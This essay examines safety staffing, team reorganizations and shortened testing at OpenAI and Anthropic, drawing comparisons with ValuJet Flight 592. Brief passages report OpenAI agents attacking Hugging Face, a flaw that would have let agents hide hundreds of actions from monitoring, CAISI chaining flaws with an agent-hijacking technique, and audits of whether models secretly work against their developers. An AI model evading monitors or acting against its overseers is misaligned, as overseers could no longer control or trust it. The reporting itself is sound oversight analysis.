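| Repeating tests when a model changes shortly before release | Whoever the team leader assigns | Nobody |

No one is responsible for the last two tasks any more. They are easy to miss because neither was anyone's whole job, and each division may assume that another is doing them. People are still assigned to the biological tests, but no second specialist checks the results or fills in when someone is ill. The engineers keep their task, but they now work for the division whose models they are testing.

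A reorganization can also leave testers with too little time. Suppose the old team of 12 needed four weeks for a full round of tests, which is 48 person-weeks of work. If the new managers let the testers spend half their time on testing, the same four weeks provide only 24 person-weeks. The company must then either take eight weeks or drop half of the work, even though nobody decided to test less.

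Before going ahead, the company could require its executives to name someone to write the combined report and give that person the authority to call testers back from all three divisions. The divisions would commit in writing to a fixed share of the testers' time, and the two biology specialists would keep checking each other's work. The company could also rehearse by giving the testers an altered model four days before a pretend launch, to see who repeats the tests. The old team would stay together until all of this was in place.

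For the later review, the company would need figures from before the split, such as the share of planned tests the team finished before each release decision and how long it took to retest a changed model. If those figures were clearly worse six months later, HSE's advice would be to change or even reverse the arrangement, however uncomfortable that was for those who proposed it.

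## Fast growth: ValuJet in 1996, OpenAI and Anthropic today

NASA's shuttle programme and BP's Texas City refinery lost staff in the years before their accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring quickly, so a growing airline may be a closer comparison. ValuJet Airlines began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 by the spring of 1996. It kept costs low partly by contracting out heavy maintenance, the major overhauls that take an aircraft out of service.

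On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 left Miami for Atlanta, caught fire, and crashed into the Everglades about 10 minutes after takeoff. All 110 people aboard died.

### Three layers of supervision

The fire started in a cargo of oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had removed from other ValuJet aircraft. The generators make oxygen for passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech's workers did not fit the safety caps that keep an unused generator from going off, and a stock clerk who didn't understand the danger labelled the generators "empty", according to AVweb's *Close-Up*. ValuJet accepted them as cargo. At least one went off in a hold that had no smoke detector or fire suppression system.

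The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) gives three probable causes of the crash. SabreTech had not properly prepared, packaged and identified the generators. ValuJet had not supervised its contractors well enough to ensure they met maintenance, training and hazardous materials requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not required smoke detection and fire suppression in this type of hold. The NTSB listed as contributing causes the FAA's inadequate monitoring of SabreTech and of ValuJet's oversight of its contractors, and its inadequate response to earlier generator fires.

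ValuJet had a policy against carrying hazardous materials, but it had not made sure that its own and its contractors' employees knew about it. The NTSB concluded that if ValuJet had trained SabreTech's staff, SabreTech "might not have mishandled" the shipment (quoted in Aerossurance's *ValuJet Flight 592*).

FAA officials had been worried about ValuJet for some time, and the agency carried out a national inspection of the airline in 1995. On 14 February 1996, the FAA's maintenance division completed a summary report which suggested that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet. The FAA chose a 120-day special inspection instead and let the airline keep flying. Flight 592 crashed before the inspection period ended. ValuJet stopped flying in June under an agreement with the FAA.

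### Whether growth was a cause

The NTSB did not list growth among the probable or contributing causes of the crash. Blaming growth is an inference from the failures of supervision it identified.

The inference is reasonable because an airline with 25 times as many aircraft has far more overhauls to supervise, and it can hire more supervisors every year while checking a smaller share of the work. The FAA's local inspectors, whose staffing levels the NTSB also examined, would have had the same difficulty. Steady growth like this is also hard to catch with management of organizational change, because an airline that adds two aircraft a month has no obvious point at which to do an assessment.

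ValuJet's growth helps explain why nobody caught SabreTech's mistake, but it explains much less about why the mistake was fatal. A small airline with one careless contractor could have had the same fire. The missing smoke detectors were also unrelated to ValuJet's size, because the FAA didn't require any airline to install them in that type of hold.

### Headcount and revenue since 2023

OpenAI is private and does not have to publish its headcount, so its figures come from the press. Pasricha, in The Information's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, gives 2023 figures for both OpenAI and Anthropic. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by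 end-2026*.

Anthropic's later figures are more reliable because they come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a registration statement. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, ahead of a stock market listing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports the headcounts from the filing.

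| | OpenAI staff | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic staff | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | – | 85 | – |
| Late 2023 | 770 | – | 300 | $41 million (full year) |
| Late 2024 | – | – | 940 | about $200 million (fourth quarter) |
| 2025 | – | $13 billion (full year) | about 1,960 (September) | $4.6 billion (full year) |
| March 2026 | 4,500 | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | – | $10 billion (third quarter) | 5,300 | $17 billion (third quarter) |

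Two of the Anthropic figures are calculations. The company said its headcount had grown by about 170 percent in the year to September 2026, which implies about 1,960 people a year earlier. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, citing an amended filing, that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024.

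The 2025 revenue figure for OpenAI is from Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Anthropic's 2023 figure is from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and its 2025 figure is from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) compares the two companies' latest quarterly revenue. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026).

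Both companies remain under financial pressure despite their growth. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly results were almost 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). It still expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Anthropic is in a stronger position, but its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. In Rasmussen's terms, OpenAI is much closer to the limit of economic failure than the Texas City refinery was in its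 record year. The accounts do not show whether this pressure affects the people who test models.

### How many people are new

Suppose a company starts the year with 100 employees and ends it with 200, and 10 of the original employees leave. The other 90 are still there, so 110 of the 200, or 55 percent, have worked there for less than a year. More generally, if headcount multiplies by *g* in a year and a share *a* of the original staff leaves, the share with under a year's service is

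1 − (1 − *a*)/*g*

If the company triples in size instead, the share is 70 percent, compared with only 10 percent if it stays the same size and people leave at the same rate. The result holds even if some of the new hires leave, because *g* is based only on the people employed at the two dates.

Neither developer seems to publish its rate of departures, so the table tries three.

| Period | *g* | Nobody leaves | 10% leave | 20% leave |
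|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 3.5 | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 3.1 | 68% | 71% | 74% |
| Anthropic, year to September 2026 | 2.7 | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| OpenAI, average year from late 2023 to March 2026 | 2.1 | 53% | 58% | 62% |

The OpenAI row is the least reliable because it assumes steady growth over more than two years, and the actual pace may have varied a lot. The unknown rate of departures doesn't matter much. At Anthropic, losing one person in five instead of nobody changes the latest year's figure by only seven percentage points. Most of the inexperience comes from growth, so a company can have it even if it keeps nearly everyone it hires.

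Over longer periods, the early headcount sets an upper limit on how many current employees can have been there since the period began, regardless of how many people left. At most 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 people, or 18 percent, can have been there since the end of 2024. At most 375 of the 4,500 people at OpenAI in March 2026, or 8 percent, can have been there since February 2023. These headcounts are consistent with a statement by David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that he was among the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, as reported in The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

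These figures are company-wide, and safety teams may differ. Neither company seems to publish a regular count of its safety staff. The Financial Times reported that most of OpenAI's planned hires would go to product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the researchers may well work on safety, but the article gave no number.

A fast-growing developer has to choose how much to expand its safety team. Suppose the team has 20 members, two of them leave, and the company grows by a factor of 2.7 in a year, as Anthropic did. If the team grows as fast as the company, it will have 18 veterans and 36 newcomers, so each veteran will have two people to train on top of their own job. If the team stays at 20, it will keep its experience, but the same number of people will have 2.7 times as much of any work that grows with the company. Keeping the team at 20 results in a higher average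 length of service but may well be worse for safety.

### More work to check

Anthropic's twelve-month revenue grew about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, while its headcount grew 2.7-fold. Mint reports that revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. This ratio is only a rough measure of how much there is to supervise, because safety tasks grow at different rates. The amount of testing for dangerous capabilities depends mainly on how many models a developer builds and how capable they are, and a thousand extra customers add little to it. The work of detecting misuse grows more directly with use.

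Anthropic told investors it estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, which gives some idea of the scale of that work. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be roughly $2 billion. Much of it may come from rival developers using Claude's answers to train their own models, which is more a commercial problem than a danger to the public. The estimate also shows that Anthropic is looking for violations. Still, Anthropic could not have had a misuse problem of this size in 2023, when its revenue was $41 million.

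The amount of internal work to check has also grown. Rai reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of it. To read this code as they did before, human reviewers would need to be far faster or far more numerous. If they rely on Claude to review it, someone has to supervise that process.

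Like ValuJet, Anthropic depends on other companies for work that affects safety. It has about $900 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, including large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. A developer's models are only as secure as the data centres that hold them, and each new data centre supplier adds safeguards that Anthropic's security staff cannot inspect as easily as those in their own offices. The comparison with SabreTech fits the smaller and newer suppliers better than Amazon and Google, which have been securing data centres for much longer than Anthropic has existed. A written security requirement is weak evidence of safety unless Anthropic also checks that the supplier's staff know about it and follow it, which ValuJet did not do. The size of the contracts does not show that Anthropic supervises any supplier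 badly.

### The case for growth

This arithmetic does not show that the developers were safer when they were small. The formula above counts someone who joins after ten years in computer security as having no service, but that person may be better at the job than anyone already there. Growth also pays for safety work that a small company cannot afford, such as monitoring at night or a second specialist to check each dangerous-capability test. At 85 people, Anthropic could hardly have staffed all of this.

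Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. According to Contrary Research, he said it had concentrated on "senior hires from top companies and theoretical physicists who learn fast". This is some evidence that Anthropic saw the risk of growing too quickly. But he was describing hiring in general and did not mention safety or security staff, and even people who learn fast need time to learn a new job. The slowdown also did not last, and the workforce has since grown more than fivefold.

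Senior recruits know their field, but they will not know which of the company's tests gave a strange result last year, why an earlier team set a threshold where it did, or which colleague to call when a monitoring system stops reporting. The Houston engineer who analysed *Columbia*'s foam strike had a similar gap in knowledge. A developer can reduce this problem by writing down the reasons for its safety decisions, pairing each newcomer with a veteran, and requiring at least one experienced person on every safety review. Pairing would already be difficult with two newcomers for every veteran.

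## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

As OpenAI grew, it repeatedly moved its safety staff between teams. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, and in July 2026 it put its remaining safety teams under a research executive. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which the company denies.

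Journalists often present these changes as a series but disagree on its length. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) calls Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart and leaves out Mission Alignment. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists all three earlier closures and still calls Preparedness the third. What each team did matters more than the count, because their jobs were very different. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a single AI system as capable as a person.

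| Team | Task | Dates | Size at the end | Where its work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and society were for AGI | Until October 2024 | Unknown | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest unclear |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | September 2024 to February 2026 | 7 | Other teams |
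| Preparedness | Assessing whether models pose catastrophic risks, and designing safeguards | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still active | Unknown | A leader for each type of risk, under the head of safety |

### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling a superintelligence. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as a human, check that it behaved as intended, and then use large amounts of compute to have it work on controlling a superintelligence. To test these checks, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them.

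Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said at the time that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). When Superalignment closed, OpenAI therefore probably had little of that earlier team left to rely on.

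The Superalignment team lasted just over ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. There were about 25 of them, about 3 percent of the 770 people the company had employed in late 2023. OpenAI explained that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

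Some people known for their concerns about AI safety had already left OpenAI. Transformer counted eight recent departures, including two Superalignment researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. This is one critic's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted.

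John Schulman, who had worked at OpenAI for almost nine years, left for Anthropic that month to focus on alignment research. But he did not criticize OpenAI's safety work, and he was confident that his former teams would "continue to thrive" without him (Fortune, 2024).

### The pledge of 20 percent of compute

OpenAI had promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Later press accounts often shorten this to 20 percent of the company's compute, which is a much larger promise, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, the pledge would have amounted to 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute.

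OpenAI's promise did not specify how much computing power the team would get each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. If in July 2023 OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips for the next four years, the team could have expected 200, 50, or as few as 10 of them in its first year. Under the third interpretation, nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year, which began in July 2026, more than two years after the team closed.

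About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could ask for more compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

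Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage became serious. Five of them said it worsened after the attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, while another said it had affected the team from the start. If it became serious only after that attempt, the team may have suffered mainly because Sutskever, the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute, had lost his position. If it was serious from the start, the company had probably never set the compute aside.

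Leike gave a similar account under his own name. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes his posts, where he wrote that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that "it was getting harder and harder to get this crucial research done". He also complained more broadly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort on security, monitoring and preparing for the next models. Ten months earlier he had said that 20 percent of compute was "not a small amount", so he evidently took the pledge seriously.

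Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work" and that delaying releases to meet its safety standard was acceptable. They favoured testing models already in development over theoretical work on future ones. This is a defensible view of research, but it suggests that OpenAI gave lower priority to the problem it had promised to solve. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

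Most of the sources are anonymous, and some may have resented the closure of their team, but they also had reasons to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which OpenAI could take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticized the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change it. The sources agree closely with Leike, so the team very likely received far less compute than it had reason to expect. It is impossible to tell whether OpenAI broke the literal wording, because there is no agreed way to calculate the 20 percent.

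The refusals matter more than the percentage for the comparison with NASA. Even after a public pledge at the highest level, the executives responsible for OpenAI's research and technology still decided every quarter how much compute the team got, much as the shuttle programme controlled the money for its own safety work.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next two teams mostly gave advice and needed little compute. AGI Readiness closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage said the team's economic research would move to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but did not say what the other staff would do. The same article lists Brundage among people at OpenAI who had faced problems over research they wanted to publish. An advisory team whose leader can't publish freely has less influence outside the company, and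 outsiders learn less from it.

OpenAI had created Mission Alignment a month earlier, on 25 September 2024, led by Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Gizmodo, he resigned in July 2026, a few days before news broke that the head of safety was also leaving. OpenAI does not seem to have given a detailed public explanation when it closed either team.

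Superalignment ran experiments on how to control future AI systems, whereas Mission Alignment promoted OpenAI's stated purpose, so it is misleading to call Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, as some reports do. Mission Alignment's seven members could not have carried on the earlier team's research as well, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked them to.

All three closures came as a leader left or changed jobs. A company would normally fill such a vacancy in an established safety function, as NASA would if its chief safety official resigned. OpenAI's teams seem to have depended on the people who led them, as safety initiatives did at Texas City.

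OpenAI continued to do alignment research. It still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in 2026. It also announced a $7.5 million grant to a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute for independent alignment research, but the grant supports work outside the company and does not show how much OpenAI does itself. Altman was vague about the company's own plans, telling the New Yorker that OpenAI would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew.

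### Safety joins research

The July 2026 reorganization affected teams much closer to product launches. Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his responsibilities included the tests for dangerous capabilities. In early July, after OpenAI decided to combine its safety and research organizations, he told staff he was leaving.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarizes a memo by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, that Wired had obtained. The safety teams would report to Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

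Chen gave two reasons for the change. In the memo, he said that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after much shorter cycles, so safety work had become harder to coordinate. He also told Wired in a statement that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

The second reason is a good one, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before launch can only approve it, ask for small changes or try to stop the launch, which is difficult by then. If the same people help plan the training, they can ask for a safer design while changes are still easy to make.

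TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that critics of the merger argue a safety team inside a research organization has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese now has to weigh research goals against safety concerns herself. Even acting in good faith, she can settle conflicts between them before they reach the Safety Advisory Group, which may never hear that anyone disagreed. Linda Ham had a similar conflict of responsibilities when she dealt with the request for photographs of *Columbia*.

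It is unclear how much independence the merger removed. TNW notes that OpenAI had already placed its safety organization under a research leader once in the previous two years. If so, the July change may have been smaller than the headlines suggested, and OpenAI had already tried some form of the integration Chen wanted. He complained that coordination was harder than ever, which suggests that the earlier attempt had not been enough, though the company had also grown a great deal since.

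Chen's first reason is stronger evidence of production pressure than anything the critics said. According to OpenAI's own research chief, faster releases had put more demands on safety work, and the company responded by reorganizing the safety staff. In July, Chen presented the faster pace as a condition that safety work had to adapt to. The memo does not show that OpenAI refused to consider a slower schedule, and the company paused some training the following month.

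### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Its last known leader, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams. The change was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026). Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

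OpenAI told TNW that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain, its "head of safety". The company made the same statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Despite the denial, the two accounts agree that OpenAI still does the work and that different senior people are responsible for different risks. TNW says explicitly that nobody disputes this division. The accounts differ on whether these people and their staff still form a team. OpenAI's statement did not mention anyone whose only job was to lead Preparedness, so the most junior person responsible for all of the risks together may be Jain, who also oversees the rest of safety systems.

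Part of the disagreement may be about wording. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson described preparedness work as distributed across several teams. If that was still true in July 2026, there may have been only a small central group to disband, and the newspaper and the company could both be describing the same change accurately.

TNW's original article argued that decisions about catastrophic risks now lay with people inside the teams that ship products. OpenAI's later statement contradicts this, because leaders who report to Jain belong to the safety organization, though that organization is itself part of research. The article's claim that no single team now has the whole picture is stronger. When the testing team in the earlier hypothetical was split up, no one was left to combine everyone's results into one report. Jain is well placed to do this at OpenAI or to assign it, but the company has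 not said publicly who does.

The timing has also raised suspicion, because the reported closure came weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The closure came too late to have caused the attack, but it could have made the response harder by giving people new managers and new duties during a crisis. However, OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so somebody was still able to recognize a serious risk and act on it. TNW points out that the company has not said who made that decision.

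### Research, advice and control over releases

None of the three teams that OpenAI definitely closed could stop a release. Superalignment did research, and of the other two, one promoted the company's mission and one gave advice. Closing them therefore did not remove a check that a model had to pass before launch, and anyone who claims that the closures made a particular product less safe would have to name another mechanism.

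The likely harm comes later. If research on controlling much more capable systems falls behind, OpenAI may find that its tests and monitoring no longer work on a future model, and it cannot quickly make up for years of missing research. BP's refusal to buy training simulators similarly had no visible effect for years. The harm is much less certain in OpenAI's case, because nobody knows whether Superalignment would have succeeded with its full share of compute.

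The Preparedness and safety systems teams matter for current releases because they produce the test results and safeguards that the Safety Advisory Group reviews. If the tests are late or incomplete, the group and everyone above it decide with poor information. Although the end of Superalignment was more dramatic, the changes of July 2026 therefore deserve more attention than the earlier closures.

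Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month as Heidecke, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The group's leadership rotates every year, so she may already have handed over the chair. Even if she had, OpenAI lost two people with long experience of its release decisions while it was reorganizing the teams that supply evidence for those decisions.

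### Who is responsible for what

Outsiders can use public information to attempt a rough version of the task list that Britain's Health and Safety Executive recommends. The table shows the latest known holder of each task at OpenAI.

| Task | Publicly known owner | What outsiders cannot trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Mia Glaese | How many people and how much compute still go to controlling superintelligence |
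| Testing for dangerous capabilities | A leader for each type of risk, under Saachi Jain | Which leader covers which risk, and how many staff each has |
| Combining test results before a release | None, though Jain would be the obvious person | Who writes the combined assessment and repeats tests if the model changes late |
| Recommending whether to release | Safety Advisory Group | Its current chair, and how often leadership rejects its advice |
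| Delaying a release against leadership's wishes | The board's Safety and Security Committee | Whether it has ever done so |
| System cards, the published reports on each model's safety tests | David Robinson, until late September 2026 | His successor |
| Preparing for AI's effects on society | The chief economist for economic research, as of 2024 | Who took over the rest of AGI Readiness's work |
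| Ethics and the company's mission | None since Chloé Bakalar and Achiam left | Whether anyone took over their work |

Someone may still be doing a task that has a gap in the right-hand column. OpenAI may have a complete list internally, and few companies publish the names of everyone responsible for a test. However, a British nuclear operator would have to keep such a list, and the regulator could check it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a formal assessment of how the July merger would affect safety tasks, so the public cannot tell whether it made one.

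The most serious gaps concern releases, particularly the combined assessment and the repetition of tests after late changes, because a shorter release cycle leaves less time to discover that nobody is doing them. The ethics vacancy probably matters less to whether a model is safe to launch, but it is unusually clear. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Bakalar, who left in August after less than a year, was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist. Unless the company has hired or appointed someone else, nobody is responsible for her work.

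David Robinson ran OpenAI's safety transparency team, and his departure affects outsiders directly because they rely on system cards. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of other media reports, exaggerates his position in its headline. He resigned at about the same time as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Both events followed months of reorganization and may have left newer staff with fewer experienced colleagues to consult.

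The main oversight bodies, at least, seem to have survived the changes. In October, the dismissed researchers published an open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers had recently worked at OpenAI, so their choice of recipients suggests that these bodies still had some role, though the letter doesn't show how much influence they had.

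In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine its safety work from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive unreleased models, source code, monitoring systems and internal documents, and can talk to the researchers involved. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

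None of the four assignments, as described, covers staffing or the division of responsibilities. Transluce's comes closest, since a test may be missing because nobody was responsible for it anymore. The assessors could make their findings more useful by asking who was supposed to run each missing test and whether that person had changed teams.

California sued OpenAI in the same month, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company had a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the case goes ahead, it might produce a fuller account, because the state may obtain memos and staffing records like those that let investigators trace the decisions at NASA and BP.

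OpenAI could also test Chen's argument. If it followed the British procedure, it would review the July merger between January and July 2027. Chen expected safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role, so the company could record how many weeks before launch they start work on each model and how often they change a training or release plan. If they start earlier but the plans never change, the merger will not have increased their influence.

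## Safety testing under launch deadlines

When OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations in July 2026, Mark Chen pointed to faster training and much shorter release cycles. A shorter cycle leaves less time for testing unless the company starts earlier, adds testers or automates more of their work. Journalists have reported rushed tests at OpenAI since 2024, but the durations they give are for different kinds of testing, and very little is public about the 2026 models.

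### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had fixed the launch date before testing began, and that the staff testing for catastrophic risks had to fit their work into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew the test results. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests had been sufficient but that the company was rethinking how it did them. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

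The party invitation suggests that the company expected the test results to support the launch, which would have made it harder for a tester with an ambiguous result to ask for another week. It is not evidence that the tests were bad.

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. Some of o3's testers had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testing had lasted six months, and that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

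METR, one of the outside groups, said in its own report that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software around the model. It expected more effort to produce higher scores. This is the most useful evidence of the three because it comes from a named organization and gives the direction of the likely error.

| Model | Release | Reported testing time | Whose testing |
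|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | At least one tester |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week | Staff testing for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week | Some testers |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No figure reported | – |

Testing time appears to fall steeply in the table, but part of the drop may come from comparing the whole testing period for one model with a single team's share of the testing for another. These launches are also well in the past, and OpenAI has since reorganized the teams that did the work.

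### What testers lose

When time is short, testers usually cut back on elicitation first. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, rather than recording what it does when first asked. Testers give the model tools, let it try many times, read the records of its failures and change the setup. They may also train a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests.

If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of 50 on average, testers who let it try 10 times have an 82 percent chance of seeing no success. With 200 attempts, the chance falls to about 2 percent. A company with enough compute can run all 200 at once, so OpenAI's point about automation has some merit. But someone still has to work out why an attempt failed before deciding what to try next.

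OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. CAISI found two flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have recorded both flaws as harmless. OpenAI had already released the product, so CAISI had no launch date to meet.

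Time also determines whether anyone tests the final version. Developers often keep training a model until close to its release, so testers start on an earlier version. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released, but even a small late change can matter. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for two later models, which were worse at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. This was a sensible repair, but it meant that any earlier refusal tests had been run on versions that OpenAI had since changed.

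Independent retesting comes last, so it is the easiest step to drop. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

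### The 2026 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the launch began, whereas Google has sometimes published such reports late. The card runs to more than 70 pages and covers deception, resistance to misuse and how easily humans can monitor the model's reasoning. It includes evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI evidently ran a wide range of tests, but the number of tests does not show how much time testers had for each one.

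Other dates give only a rough idea of the timeline. On 7 August, 27 days before launch, OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. On 19 August, 15 days before launch, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Only some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new standards. The security measures may therefore also have delayed some safety tests, although OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

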